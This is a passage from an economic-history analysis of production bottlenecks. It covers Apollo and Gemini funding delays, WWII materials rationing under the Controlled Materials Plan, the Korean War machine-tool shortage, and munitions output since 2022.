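The companies' offers in 1962 support the same conclusion. McDonnell was finishing the design of the Phantom fighter and had engineers to spare, and Webb told Kennedy that the aerospace industry had more capacity than NASA's program could absorb. Webb had an interest in saying so, because it made the contractors' proposals look self-serving. Still, Boeing is unlikely to have offered 3,100 extra workers with no prospect of finding them.

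Levine reports that most of the contractors' new scientists and engineers came from other industrial firms or from other plants of the same company. Between January 1962 and January 1964, the number of scientists and engineers that NASA's programs required rose by 46,600, about 30 percent of the growth in the country's total requirement as estimated by the Labor Department. The percentage is rough because the national figures are interpolated between 1960 and 1970. NASA's share of the total was still only 4.6 percent in 1964, but a program that takes up almost a third of the growth is probably displacing some other research.

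A shortage of people doesn't seem to explain the main delays, however.

| Delay | What happened | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Launch-site contracts in Florida, autumn 1962 | Nearly $10 million of construction was ready for contracts, but headquarters had not released the funds | Money: slow release, not too small a sum |
| Agena target vehicle for Gemini, late 1962 | NASA cut its budget for the year from $27 million to $10.3 million | Money |
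| Centaur, a hydrogen-fueled upper stage | Engineers underestimated the difficulty by a factor of three, in Seamans's view | Design knowledge |
| Lunar module, the lander | NASA chose its builder in late 1962; a module able to land was ready only in summer 1969 | Design knowledge, perhaps also money |
| Saturn V rocket | NASA planned six uncrewed flights, each testing part of the rocket, before a crewed one | Serial testing |
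| Apollo after the launch-pad fire of January 1967 | The overall schedule slipped by more than a year | Design knowledge |

At the launch site, a larger appropriation would have made little difference in the short run, because it would have met the same delays. The fiscal 1963 appropriation became law on October 3, 1962, three months into the fiscal year. Later that month the launch center's director, Kurt Debus, complained to Holmes that he could not award contracts that had already gone through bidding. On November 6 headquarters approved $22 million for the Moon rocket's launch complex, but none of it was for building the facilities. By December 27 the center had $168 million.

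### The lander

In hindsight, the lunar module determined the landing date. *Chariots for Apollo* describes it as the potential pacing item as early as the end of 1962. NASA picked the module's builder about a year after it picked North American, because it first had to decide how the astronauts would reach the surface. Most of what Webb said the $427 million would buy was for rockets and Gemini, so the money would mostly have sped up work that didn't determine the landing date. Some of the deferred spacecraft hardware on Webb's list may have been for the lunar module, but the list doesn't show whether it was.

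The commentary published by NASA argues that no increase in funding at any time would have produced a working lander before the summer of 1969, because the designers had to solve basic technical problems.

That is hard to confirm from the budget. According to *Funding*, an appendix listing Apollo's money by item, NASA gave the command and service modules $345 million in fiscal 1963 and $546 million in 1964, an increase of 58 percent. The lunar module's funding rose only 10 percent, from $123 million to $135 million, and peaked in 1967 at $473 million. The small rise in 1964 could mean that the lunar module's designers had no use for more money that year, or that they had less than they could have used. The published budget doesn't include evidence that would settle this, such as a list of design tasks that the builder left unstaffed for lack of funds.

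### What happened to the schedule

Holmes resigned in June 1963 after further disputes with Webb. His successor, George Mueller, ordered a review and found that Holmes had been right about the slippage. At the pace of September 1963, the first landing might not happen until 1971.

This seems to support Holmes, but Webb's late-1967 target assumed $6.2 billion for NASA in fiscal 1964, and Congress appropriated only $5.1 billion. Part of the slippage may have come from that later $1.1 billion shortfall, so the dates alone don't show how much of the delay Holmes's $427 million would have prevented.

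To save time, Mueller changed the order of the work. NASA had planned to test the rocket's parts over a series of flights. Instead, it flew them all together from the start, an approach that became known as all-up testing. Mueller cut the uncrewed Saturn V flights from six to three, of which NASA flew two, and dropped the crewed flights of the smaller Saturn I. When tasks have to follow each other, extra money can shorten each one somewhat, but removing a task saves all the time it would have taken. All-up testing was riskier, because a failure is harder to trace and can destroy more hardware.

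Even so, the target date for the first landing slipped to late 1968, and the Apollo 1 fire delayed it again. Apollo landed in July 1969, more than two years after the date Holmes had hoped to meet with extra money.

### Gemini on a short budget

*Reprogramming Gemini*, part of a history of the project, describes how Gemini's managers had to say in the autumn of 1962 how much time they would lose if they got less money, rather than how much they would save with more.

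The Air Force, which supplied the Titan II launch rocket, said it needed $77.5 million for 1963, but the Gemini project office had $59.3 million. The office cut the engine tests to 34 firings, less than a fifth of the original number. The Air Force and its contractors objected because they judged a part reliable only if it rarely failed over many tests. The project office thought rigorous tests of whether each part worked would ensure enough reliability without many repetitions. For the same reason, it expected to halve the $2.7 million reliability program at Martin, the rocket's builder. If the office was right, some of the original tests were unnecessary, and cutting them saved money with little delay.

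The cuts to the Agena, the rocket stage that Gemini's crews were to meet in orbit, were more painful. The project office limited it to $10.3 million for the year. Lockheed, its builder, was spending $2 million a month in October, and the limit for November was $650,000. Friedrich Duerr, who managed the Agena for NASA, warned that this budget might delay it by 14 months, and that $12.7 million would cut the delay to five and a half. By his figures, the extra $2.4 million would save up to eight and a half months, at less than $300,000 a month. Holmes was asking for $70 million to $85 million for each month saved on Apollo.

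The difference shows why a marginal test has to be applied to individual components. A whole program may have little use for more money while one of its parts is badly short of it. But cheaply saving a month on the Agena would not have brought forward the Moon landing, or even the first Gemini flight, which didn't need a target.

The delay Duerr had forecast also shrank. After Lockheed replanned the work, NASA accepted a schedule four months late at the $10.3 million level. The new plan also cut the estimated total cost of the Agena program by $32.7 million, to as little as $44.1 million. Forecasts made during a budget fight tend to come from people who want the money, so a manager should ask for a replanned schedule before accepting such a forecast. The four-month estimate may also have been optimistic, since Duerr had called even the $12.7 million version a "maximum risk program" with no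 allowance for trouble.

The error in the Gemini forecast was larger than the time the extra money was supposed to save. Holmes's chart put the first crewed flight in October 1963 with the extra money and in February 1964 without it, a difference of four months. *Project Apollo* (Seamans, 2005) gives March 1965 for that flight, Gemini 3, thirteen months later than the chart's date without the extra money.

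### What a month costs

Finishing the same job sooner usually raises its cost, an effect economists call time compression. Bell's *Memorandum for the President*, sent to Kennedy a week before the meeting, can be used to estimate the effect. The table gives the funds he listed for the lunar landing program under each target date.

| Target date | 1963 ($bn) | 1964 | 1965 | 1966 | 1967 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
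| Late 1967 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 15.1 |
| Mid-1967 | 3.1 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 15.1 |
| Late 1966 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 16.9 |

On these figures, the first six months saved would add nothing to the total cost, because NASA would spend $0.4 billion sooner and save it in 1965 and 1966. The next six months would cost $1.8 billion, or $300 million a month. Bell called the mid-1967 plan the "optimum" schedule. A slower schedule doesn't save money, since teams and test sites cost money for as long as they exist, and a faster one quickly gets expensive.

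According to Webb's letter, a late-1966 landing would be expensive because it would need extensive overtime, double and triple shifts, parallel testing of all the rocket's stages, and alternative versions of some components in case the first choice failed. Much of this work would be wasted if everything went well. The schedule would also have no room for a significant failure in a test or flight. Bell concluded that the crash plan did not make an earlier landing certain enough to justify the cost, and he expected any of the schedules to slip by as much as a year.

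These were rough forecasts. Webb admitted that the late-1966 estimate did not rest on detailed plans. The totals also stop in June 1967, so they leave out the final months of the slower schedules and overstate the extra cost of speed. Errors in the other direction were just as likely. Dryden told Kennedy that nearly every program had cost two to three times its first estimate, while Seamans expected Apollo to grow by no more than 60 percent. Either figure is far larger than the 12 percent difference between the crash plan and the slowest one.

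The pattern fits Freeman and Van Reenen's general assumption about research budgets, that doubling the speed of a buildup more than doubles the disruption. This is weak support, because the estimates came from managers who already believed the assumption.

Higher pay is another reason why a faster program costs more. Goolsbee calculated that it makes conventional estimates of the effect of research spending 30 to 50 percent too high. If so, $427 million would buy only as much research as $285 million to $330 million would buy according to those estimates.

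This probably did not apply in full to Apollo in late 1962. Boeing and McDonnell had engineers available, which should have held pay down at first. The discount probably mattered more as the program grew, since Apollo at its peak took 32 percent of the federal research and development budget, according to Seamans. Goolsbee measured an average effect of federal research money, so his result can't show how much one agency's ramp raised pay in a particular year, and it doesn't estimate the months lost. To estimate both, a researcher would need the pay and hours of Apollo engineers by specialty, the same data for engineers in those specialties whose employers had no space contracts, and the date each team finished its task.

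## Rationing scarce materials when orders exceed supply

Webb could turn down Holmes's request because no contractor was yet counting on the money. By the spring of 1942, the American armed forces had already signed contracts that required more steel, copper and aluminum than the country had. Until new plants open, a government facing such a shortage has to choose which orders will wait. It can ration by price, rank the orders by priority, allot the materials among users, or cut the program.

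### Four ways to decide who waits

Suppose a country's mills make 100 tons of steel a month. The navy has ordered 70 tons, the army 50 and the railroads 30, so orders exceed output by half.

If the price of steel is free to rise, the railroads will probably drop out first, because they have to earn back what they spend. The army and the navy then bid against each other with money from the same treasury. The argument for prices is that each firm knows best how much steel it can do without, and that a high price pays the mills to work extra shifts. This argument is weaker when most buyers are public agencies, or contractors with something like the insatiable demand that Kornai described.

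If officials rank the orders and put the navy first, the navy gets 70 tons, the army gets 30 and the railroads get nothing. Officials can set up a ranking quickly, without knowing how much steel there is. But they may learn too late that the shipyards depend on parts that come by rail.

If mills can make 100 tons of steel, officials might allot 60 to the navy, 25 to the army and 15 to the railroads. Each user can then plan around its share. To set the shares, officials need a forecast of output, an estimate of every user's needs, and a large staff to check both.

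Only cutting the program removes the excess orders. *Full Tide of War*, part of the official history of the war administration, argues that controls can't help when the total load is too heavy. The Army cut its 1942 supply program from $62 billion in February to $45 billion in April and $38 billion in May, raised it to $40 billion in September, and cut it again in November to $31 billion, about what it received that year. Cuts are slow because every agency defends its own orders, so officials need some way to ration materials in the meantime.

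### How priority ratings lost their meaning

The United States began in the summer of 1940 by giving some military orders a priority rating of A, B or C, each with ten subdivisions. *Defensive War*, another part of the official history, and *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) describe how the system broke down.

1. Officials gave too many contracts the top grade, A-1. If a delivery was late, nobody could then blame the official who had rated it.
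2. Contractors passed the grade on. A firm with an A-rated contract could put that rating on any material it judged it needed, and usually did.
3. The government added higher grades. In November 1941 it split A-1 into ten steps, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and later it added AA and AAA.
4. Ratings lost their connection to supply. The War Production Board divided each quarter's materials among the programs, but the officials issuing ratings didn't keep within those shares. Ratings also had no expiry date.
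5. Suppliers went back to filling orders by date. A manufacturer with too many AA-1 orders had to fill them in the order they arrived. The Navy could therefore receive electrical equipment for ships a year from launching while an urgent Army order waited.

By then a rating was only a "hunting license" for materials, because orders with the same rating could exceed supply. If mills make 100 tons of steel a month and A-1 orders come to 40 tons, every A-1 customer gets its steel that month. If A-1 orders come to 160 tons, 60 tons must wait, and the mill can't tell from the grade which orders to delay. A new grade above A-1 solves the problem only until orders carrying it also exceed 100 tons a month.

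The shortage also gave everyone a reason to ask for too much. According to HistoryNet, manufacturers overstated their needs to get as much material as possible, and Secretary of War Henry Stimson compared the result to "hungry dogs quarreling over a very inadequate bone." Officials found that some shipyards held steel they could not use for 18 months, while the country urgently needed escort vessels. Some supply officers were rushing to finish goods in 1942 that the military would have stored for two years. A firm that expects to get two-thirds of what it requests can protect itself by requesting 50 percent more than it needs. When every firm does this, none of them gains, and officials can no longer tell how much is needed. Developers who request power for one data center from several utilities obscure the true demand in the same way.

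The board's first replacement was the Production Requirements Plan, compulsory from the third quarter of 1942. Each plant reported its orders, ratings and stocks to officials in Washington, who told it how much of each metal it could buy. In principle this let officials match a plant's copper to its steel, and the reports did reveal large excess stocks. But many manufacturers didn't know which metals went into which finished weapon, and critics pointed out that a plant could close because officials had lost its form. The Army opposed the plan, which would have replaced its own ratings.

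### How the Controlled Materials Plan worked

In September 1942 Nelson gave control of materials to Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker. Eberstadt combined the British system for allotting steel, a scheme from automotive engineers to give each main contractor warrants for materials, and the military's proposal to distribute its own share of each metal. The board announced the resulting Controlled Materials Plan on November 2. It took partial effect on April 1, 1943, and became compulsory on July 1.

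The plan rationed only steel, copper and aluminum. It worked through claimant agencies, such as the War Department, the Navy and the Maritime Commission, each of which represented a group of users. There were seven claimant agencies at first and fourteen by August 1943, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943).

1. Each contractor collected a bill of materials for its product, including the parts that subcontractors made. The War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) told firms to count scrap and rejected pieces, and to state how long before delivery they needed the metal.
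2. The claimant agency multiplied these amounts by the number of items it wanted and sent the totals to the board.
3. The board's Requirements Committee compared all the requests with expected supply and gave each agency an allotment.
4. The agency cut its program to fit, then divided the allotment among its prime contractors, the firms that dealt with it directly.
5. Each prime contractor kept what it needed and passed the rest to its subcontractors, who did the same.
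6. The allotment number traveled with each order to the mill, which treated it as a ration ticket. Anyone who cheated risked a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

Makers of standard goods sold to many customers, such as small parts, could get their allotments directly from the board. Gropman stresses that mills no longer looked at ratings when delivering the three metals, because every approved program had an equal claim. Most other materials stayed under the priority system.

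All the figures in this example are invented except the 85 percent. An army wants 2,000 tanks in the fourth quarter of 1943. Each needs 50 tons of carbon steel, so the army asks for 100,000 tons. The board gave agencies about 85 percent of the carbon steel they asked for that quarter, so the army receives 85,000 tons, enough for 1,700 tanks. One builder is making 425 of those tanks and receives 21,250 tons. It keeps 13,000 tons for hulls and passes 8,250 tons to its subcontractors. A transmission maker gets 3,000 tons of that and passes 1,000 to a forge, which places its order with a mill.

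If the army has copper for only 1,600 tanks, it must either cut the program again or persuade the board to give it more copper. If it cuts the program, it will have 5,000 tons of steel left over, which it should return for another agency to use. The plan's main advantage was that it let officials make this comparison, which they could not have done from a pile of A-1 orders.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff reproduce the board's actual figures for that quarter.

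| Fourth quarter of 1943 | Requested | Expected supply | Allotted to agencies | Passed to prime contractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel (million short tons) | 19.6 | 15.4 | 16.7 | 15.9 |
| Alloy steel (million short tons) | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Copper (million pounds) | 450 | 345 | 364 | 331 |
| Copper alloys (million pounds) | 2,175 | 1,819 | 1,896 | 1,823 |
| Aluminum (million pounds) | 803 | 782 | 728 | 686 |

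The board deliberately allotted more steel and copper than it expected the mills to make, perhaps to keep the mills running at full capacity. Agencies then passed on less than they had received, which was officially called "allotment attrition." The amounts of copper and aluminum that reached prime contractors were even below the expected supply.

### Did the plan raise output?

Many historians credit the plan with solving the materials problem. Eliot Janeway wrote in 1951 that it nearly doubled munitions output, from just over $30 billion in 1942 to almost $60 billion in 1943. Gropman also thinks it worked well, though he notes that it took many thousands of people to run.

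Landon-Lane and Rockoff point out that annual figures can't support Janeway's claim, because the plan became compulsory only halfway through 1943. They instead used the War Production Board's monthly index of munitions output, which weights physical quantities by fixed prices, and separate series for ships, aircraft, guns and other goods. By July 1943, total munitions output had already reached 86 percent of its wartime peak.

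They then looked for months in which the trend of output changed, by letting average monthly growth shift at each possible date in turn and picking the date where the shift was clearest. For total munitions, the trend changed in January 1942 and December 1943. Output rose by 0.65 index points a month before the first date and by 4.35 points between the two, then fell by 0.77 points a month. The trend did not change in April or July 1943. Growth in ammunition output sped up in February 1943, before the plan took effect, and growth in gun production slowed that January.

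A second test related monthly growth in output to the number of unemployed workers, with a separate term for the months after the plan began. It used data from January 1942 to each series' peak, because the contract cuts after the peak would have made the plan look harmful. Total munitions output grew an estimated 1.16 percentage points a month faster after the plan began, but this difference is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimates for individual types of goods were also insignificant, and the one for aircraft was negative.

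The metals data are consistent with these results. Copper output peaked in June 1943, aluminum in October and steel the following March, and each then declined because orders fell. Landon-Lane and Rockoff take the unused allotments as a further sign that the metals were no longer very scarce, since people seldom let valuable ration tickets lapse. In shipyards, output per hour of work rose about 12 percent between the start of the compulsory plan and the peak of production, which they treat as the most the plan could have added. Long production runs of the same ship probably explain most of the gain.

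The second test would miss even a large effect, because the reported error on the 1.16-point estimate implies a range from roughly −4 to +7 points a month. The dates are stronger evidence, because most of the rise in output happened before July 1943, and the plan was not yet running then, so it could not have caused that part of the rise.

The best reply is that total output is the wrong measure. Eberstadt's plan was meant to give each program all the metals it needed at the same time and to keep the programs in balance. A munitions index counts a hull without an engine as partial progress, and it doesn't show whether landing craft arrived in time for a landing. The British historian Alan Milward argued that without the plan there would not have been enough steel for landing craft. The plan may also be part of the reason shortages eased in 1943, because agencies had to start drawing up honest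 requirements when the board announced it in November 1942, months before the dates that the second test uses. Landon-Lane and Rockoff answer that few manufacturers believed the announcement, and that those who did had a reason to hoard.

A better test would compare deliveries with schedules, program by program, before and after the plan. It would also have to account for components such as valves, motors and bearings, which the plan didn't ration. According to the official history, some of the worst shortages were in these parts. In February 1943 the board began to control them separately, and makers of the scarcest parts needed its approval to accept orders. At first, the plan largely failed to constrain the aircraft program. The office that allotted the program's aluminum overstated its needs and didn't cut production plans when it received less.

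Landon-Lane and Rockoff suggest that the buildup resembled a gold rush, with high profits and government financing drawing firms and workers into war production. Corporate profits after tax did rise from $6.1 billion in 1939 to $9.0 billion in 1942, in constant prices. But their tests only provide evidence against the plan as the cause and don't test the gold-rush explanation. The fastest growth came in 1942, when the government issued most of its roughly 400 orders against using scarce materials in particular products and its 350 orders limiting civilian goods. Many manufacturers could no longer make cars, so profits may not have been their only reason for making tanks.

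### The plan's return and the powers that remain

The government brought back the Controlled Materials Plan in July 1951 under the Defense Production Act of 1950, for the same three metals, and ended it in 1953. As in 1943, the plan began about a year after the rush of orders. Its effect is again hard to isolate because the stretch-out followed a few months later.

The act's powers over prices, wages and consumer rationing lapsed in 1953. Congress has renewed others many times, usually for a few years, so a planner has to check which are in force. The main ones let the president allot materials, finance new capacity with loans and purchase commitments, and require firms to accept and fill priority orders. The priority system has two grades, DO for most defense orders and DX for a small number of programs of the highest urgency. Firms must fill DX orders before DO orders, and both before ordinary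 ones. With so few grades, the system can work only if officials keep DX rare.

Such an order can leave other customers short, as happened during the Covid-19 vaccine program. In December 2020 Horizon Therapeutics warned that it would run short of Tepezza, its drug for thyroid eye disease. Government priority orders had required Catalent, the contractor that filled the vials, to give Tepezza's production slots to vaccines. Supplies resumed the following spring. The government may well have been right to put vaccines first, but the shortage hurt patients with another illness, and the vaccine budget did not include that harm.

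### One program at the head of the line

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the best case for ranking orders by priority. It began in 1942 with an AA-3 rating, below the most urgent weapons. On September 19, two days after the Army put him in charge, Leslie Groves asked Donald Nelson, chairman of the War Production Board, for authority to issue AAA ratings, the highest grade. Nelson refused until Groves threatened to tell the president that the board was obstructing the project. Groves promised to use AAA only when he had to. Routine orders kept a lower rating and did not get AA-1 until July 1944.

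The AAA rating could work because the project was small. It cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945, less than 1 percent of the $220 billion of munitions, war construction and war plant that the country produced from 1942 to 1944. At its peak it employed about 125,000 people, while the munitions industry employed 9.6 million. If the Army had given AAA to every tank and aircraft, Groves's authority would have been worth no more than an A-1 rating was in 1941.

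A project that takes a small share of total spending can still need a large share of one material. The magnets at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, needed so much metal for their windings that the Manhattan Project borrowed about 14,700 tons of silver from the Treasury to use in place of copper. The same volume of copper would have weighed some 25 million pounds, or about 7 percent of a quarter's supply of unalloyed copper in late 1943. The loan left that copper for other users and took almost nothing from the war effort, since the silver was lying in vaults.

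Groves had no such substitute for pumps, valves and electrical equipment. Suppliers filled AAA orders for these before all others, and the programs that lost their place were probably those already competing for the same parts, such as escort vessels, synthetic rubber and aviation gasoline. How much they lost depended on the project's share of each factory's output. A planner who wants to put one program first should therefore calculate its share of every scarce input and expect trouble wherever that share is large.

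### Signs that a tool is failing

| Tool | Warning signs |
|---|---|
| Prices | Prices rise but output doesn't; agencies bid against each other; suppliers that the program depends on can't afford materials |
| Priority ratings | A growing share of orders carries the top grade; officials add a new grade; suppliers fill top-rated orders by date received |
| Allotments | Requests grow faster than production plans; plants pile up metal; finished parts wait for a component that nobody rations |
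| Cutting the program | Agencies restore the cuts within months; easy items run ahead of schedule while hard ones fall behind; suppliers stand idle |

According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, when many firms in one field ask for special ratings, it is an early warning that usually points to a more basic problem, such as too little capacity to make a part. Raising the ratings hides that problem and shifts the shortage to someone else.

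Unused allotments are harder to interpret, because they may mean that agencies asked for too much, that a missing component has stopped production, or that the shortage is over. The mills' order books help to tell these apart. If mills have spare capacity and the program is on schedule, the government can probably stop rationing. If deliveries are late despite the spare capacity, the bottleneck is somewhere else, and officials should look for it among the parts they don't control.

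## Building new capacity and how long it takes

Rationing determines who gets scarce goods, but it leaves the amount industry can produce roughly unchanged. Increasing that amount requires building plants, equipping them, training workers and learning to run the plants at full speed. Money shortens some of these steps much more than others.

Two new factories for 155 mm artillery shells, the standard size for NATO's heavy guns, have had very different results. Rheinmetall, a German arms maker, built its plant at Unterlüß in 15 months and opened it in August 2025, according to UNN's *The new Rheinmetall plant has already delivered tens of thousands* (2026). It expects to make 140,000 shells there in 2026 and to reach full output of 350,000 a year in 2027, so reaching full output would take at least as long as construction did. In Mesquite, Texas, the US Army spent $469 million on a plant that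 had made no metal shell parts two years after its completion, as CBS News' *Defense watchdog finds new 155mm artillery plant failed to produce parts* (2026) reports.

### The machine-tool shortage of 1951–1952

A new plant sometimes has to wait for equipment because the equipment makers are short of capacity too. This happened during the Korean War with machine tools, the powered lathes, grinders and presses that shape metal parts. Most of what follows comes from hearings held in early 1952 and summarized in the Senate Select Committee on Small Business' *Machine-Tool Shortages* (1952).

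The industry was small for its importance, with about 300 companies and normal sales of $300 million a year, roughly one month's sales at a large carmaker. After the Second World War the government had sold off its surplus tools at about 20 cents on the dollar, which ruined the market for new ones. In July 1950 the industry shipped only $25 million of tools. Many of the old tools could not make parts for jet engines.

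The supply of tools limited engine production, which in turn limited aircraft production. The Air Force first wanted 2,400 engines a month, then cut the figure in stages to 800 and moved the planned peak from 1953 to 1955. Harold Boyer, who chaired the government's Aircraft Production Board, testified that the early cuts reflected what industry could produce and that only the last broad cut was made for budget reasons. For engines, at least, industry's limits forced much of the stretch-out.

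| Product, March 1952 | Tools needed for full production | Tools received |
|---|---|---|
| Buick, tank transmission | 2,859 | 1,988 |
| Buick, J-65 jet engine | 7,296 | 1,140 |
| Westinghouse, J-40 jet engine | 3,800 | 2,000 |

Westinghouse had more than half its tools but could not start production, because 400 of the missing ones were essential. Buick was supposed to begin building test engines by May 1952, but some tools for its pilot line, which needed roughly one of each type, were not due until 1954. Pratt & Whitney, another engine maker, reported waits of one to three years for tools. A small Houston firm had ordered a lathe in September 1950 for delivery the following May, and the builder had since postponed delivery five times.

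The price freeze of January 1951 was one of the most serious reasons tool builders did not expand faster. A tool takes 6 to 12 months to build, so the prices on tools shipped just before the freeze often dated from before the war, when labor and materials were cheaper. Bell and Crane add that manufacturers refused government orders partly because they lacked working capital.

New workers also lowered efficiency at first. Warner & Swasey, a Cleveland tool builder with 600 production workers, hired nearly 1,000 people in the second half of 1950, too many for its experienced staff to train. Its overall efficiency fell by about 37 percent. If all the recruits worked in production and none left, the company had 167 percent more production workers but only about 69 percent more output. Turnover made the problem worse at the Bullard Company, which hired about 2,870 people in fourteen months while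 about 1,470 left.

### The government's remedies

In July 1951 the Office of Defense Mobilization ordered a coordinated program to expand tool production. Officials raised the price ceiling in August and gave tool builders first claim on tools for their own plants. In December they gave the builders the same standing as military programs in buying steel, copper and aluminum. The draft board deferred tool workers. Builders also subcontracted work to about 1,200 other companies, many of which had lost business because of the metal shortage, and these companies soon accounted for more than 20 percent of output.

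Officials also looked for existing tools. The Navy released idle machines, which tool builders could use immediately. By mid-May 1952 a search of schools and colleges had located 2,681 surplus tools, and officials had allotted 397 of them to contractors or the armed forces. According to press reports that the committee investigated, the Des Moines University of Lawsonomy had paid $4,480 for 62 surplus tools that had cost the government $204,417, then sold 45 of them for more than $120,000. A mission to Japan inspected about 26,000 stored machines and found only about 150 American ones worth taking.

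| | July 1950 | July 1951 | Early 1952 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly shipments ($ million) | 25 | 48 | 86 |
| Order backlog, in months of output | – | 23 | 17 |

Bell and Crane put the backlog at 22 months in the summer of 1951. The wait fell from 23 months to 17 because output nearly doubled in six months, from $48 million to $86 million a month. Multiplying the wait by monthly output suggests that the order book grew over that time, from about $1.1 billion to about $1.5 billion.

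It is uncertain how much of this the remedies achieved. The figures come from Swan Bergstrom, who ran the program and was also a vice president of a large tool maker. Shipments had already nearly doubled in the year before the July 1951 order, and builders must have started many of the tools they shipped that winter before the remedies took effect. Higher price ceilings also raised the dollar totals. Boyer credited part of the relief to the stretched military schedules, and by May 1952 shipments exceeded new orders by 13 percent. Still, growth was clearly faster after July 1951, and tool builders had asked for much the same help in September 1950 without result.

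Until January 1952 the Defense Department had no agreed list of which weapons should get tools first, which caused a delay that had nothing to do with money. The list put 15 programs in a top group and ranked about 275 others by letting the Air Force, the Navy and the Army take turns. Bergstrom told the senators that if the list had come a year earlier, many more weapons would have been finished by the time of the hearings.

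### Who bears the risk of an idle plant

Tool builders remembered what had happened after 1945. A company that expands for a war may be left with an empty plant when it ends, so it needs either a very high price or someone to share the loss. In both wars the government took on part of that risk.

In the Second World War, a federal agency, the Defense Plant Corporation, built factories and leased them to private firms. During the Korean War, the government bought tools and rented them to tool builders that did not want to commit their own funds.

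The Air Force had urged a program of giant presses for aircraft parts since 1942, but aircraft makers thought in 1948 that their needs didn't justify the expense. In the early 1950s the Air Force agreed to finance 17 presses for about $400 million. The money removed the firms' objection immediately, but the first press would not be ready for testing until late 1953, and the last not until late 1954 or early 1955.

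**Fast tax write-offs.** A company normally deducts the cost of a machine from its taxable income over the machine's working life. Tax guidance set that life at 25 years for a turret lathe, but both wartime governments let firms deduct the cost of certified defense plant over five. Suppose a firm buys $1 million of lathes and pays tax at an illustrative rate of 50 percent. It saves $20,000 of tax a year over 25 years, or $100,000 a year over five. The total is $500,000 either way, but at 5 percent interest the five-year savings are worth about $433,000 on the day of purchase and the 25-year savings about $282,000. The difference amounts to a subsidy of about 15 percent of the price. The firm has also written off the whole cost before a likely fall in demand.

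By early 1952 the government had certified more than $176 million of new facilities for tool builders. The industry's 300 companies had invested an average of about $800,000 each, or $240 million in all, so the certified expansion was worth nearly three-quarters of what the industry already owned. Some firms would have expanded anyway, but the certificates don't show how many.

**Advance purchase contracts.** The government promised to buy machine tools before any weapons maker had ordered them, through contracts that officials called pool orders. It signed more than $1 billion of these contracts, equal to more than three years of the industry's normal sales. Builders could get financing and start work early, while the government took the risk that nobody would want the tools.

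In January 1951 the Air Force said it needed large numbers of a particular lathe, and officials arranged for Fisher Body, a division of General Motors, to make 757 of them under Bullard's name. Each would cost about $90,600, compared with about $38,000 for those Bullard made itself. The parties did not agree on a contract until September. In November Bullard reported that it could find no buyers, and in February 1952, weeks before the first lathe was due, the government cancelled the $10 million contract. The Air Force had cut its aircraft schedules and switched to other tools. A shorter negotiation might have delivered the lathes while contractors still wanted them, but it might also have left the government with hundreds of surplus lathes.

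### Can pressure raise the ceiling?

Besides building new plant, industry can raise output when workers and managers find better ways to use the plant they have. The main evidence on this comes from American aircraft factories between 1942 and 1945. Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, used monthly reports that manufacturers had to send to the Army's air forces. The reports cover 61 plants and 83 aircraft models, and give the hours of work that went into the last plane delivered each month and the floor space in use.

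Comparing busy and quiet plants would be misleading, because the government gave more orders to plants it expected to perform well. Ilzetzki therefore used changes in military strategy. He sorted aircraft into six types, such as bombers, fighters and transports, and predicted each production line's orders from other lines' output of the same type. When the military needed more bombers, orders tended to rise at every bomber line, whatever its efficiency.

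He found that one percent more demand raised output per hour by about a third of a percent within a year. Total factor productivity, which also accounts for the floor space in use, rose by a similar amount. In plants that had been running their equipment hardest at the start, output per hour grew about 60 percent more than in the other plants, and total factor productivity grew about twice as much.

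If the estimate held for very large changes, a line whose orders doubled would make about 26 percent more planes per hour of labor after a year (2^⅓ = 1.26), so it would need about 59 percent more labor and floor space instead of 100 percent more. This is a long extrapolation from a small effect, but the industry's totals are consistent with it. From January 1942 to the peak, plane production grew about 3.5-fold, while labor hours and floor space grew about 2.5-fold.

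Managers replaced methods close to handwork with assembly lines and interchangeable parts. They also sent more work to small outside shops, whose share of the hours on a typical plane rose from 10 to 30 percent. After a surge in orders, the plants with the least spare capacity did this much more than the others. Boehm and Pandalai-Nayar found that supply curves steepen near full capacity. Ilzetzki's result suggests that enough pressure can also shift the curve outward, though this takes months.

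The study has several limits:

- The size of the effect is uncertain. Ilzetzki's 2021 slides, also titled *Learning by Necessity*, gave a gain of 0.2 percent instead of a third. Ilzetzki's published article keeps the finding that gains were concentrated in the plants under most strain.
- The method compares production lines with one another. It misses improvements that spread to every plant, so the industry's total gain may have been larger.
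- Ilzetzki could not cleanly separate learning from the benefits of producing at a larger scale, or show how long the gains lasted.
- His evidence on new production methods comes partly from counting reports in newspapers and company accounts. He calls it suggestive.
- Aircraft makers in 1942 had not yet adopted methods that carmakers had used for decades. A factory that already runs a modern assembly line has less to gain.

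The last limit matters most for current programs. Warner & Swasey's efficiency fell sharply under the same kind of pressure, but its figure covers the first six months of hiring, while Ilzetzki's gains built up over a year. The aircraft data also show that pressure doesn't remove the wait for buildings, since spending on structures produced working floor space about nine months later.

### Munitions since 2022

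Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 raised demand for artillery shells, and the war with Iran later used up many interceptors, the missiles that shoot down other missiles. France has doubled its production of 155 mm shells, from 30,000 in 2022 to 60,000 a year now, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armement : la France veut multiplier sa production d'obus par cinq* (2026). Gulf News' *Trump says the US is 'building more weapons than ever'* lists current and planned production capacity for American missiles.

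| | Now, per month | Planned, per month | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 155 mm shells, France | 5,000 | 12,500 | 2029 |
| 155 mm shells, Unterlüß plant | 11,700 (2026 average) | 29,200 | 2027 |
| Patriot PAC-3 interceptors | 50 | 167 | 2030 |
| THAAD interceptors | 8 | 33 | – |
| SM-6 naval interceptors | 10 | more than 42 | – |

These are annual figures divided by twelve, and deliveries to the Pentagon are lower. Analysts estimate that it receives about 20 Patriots a month, and they expect no THAAD deliveries in 2026. Some of the other Patriots probably go to foreign buyers.

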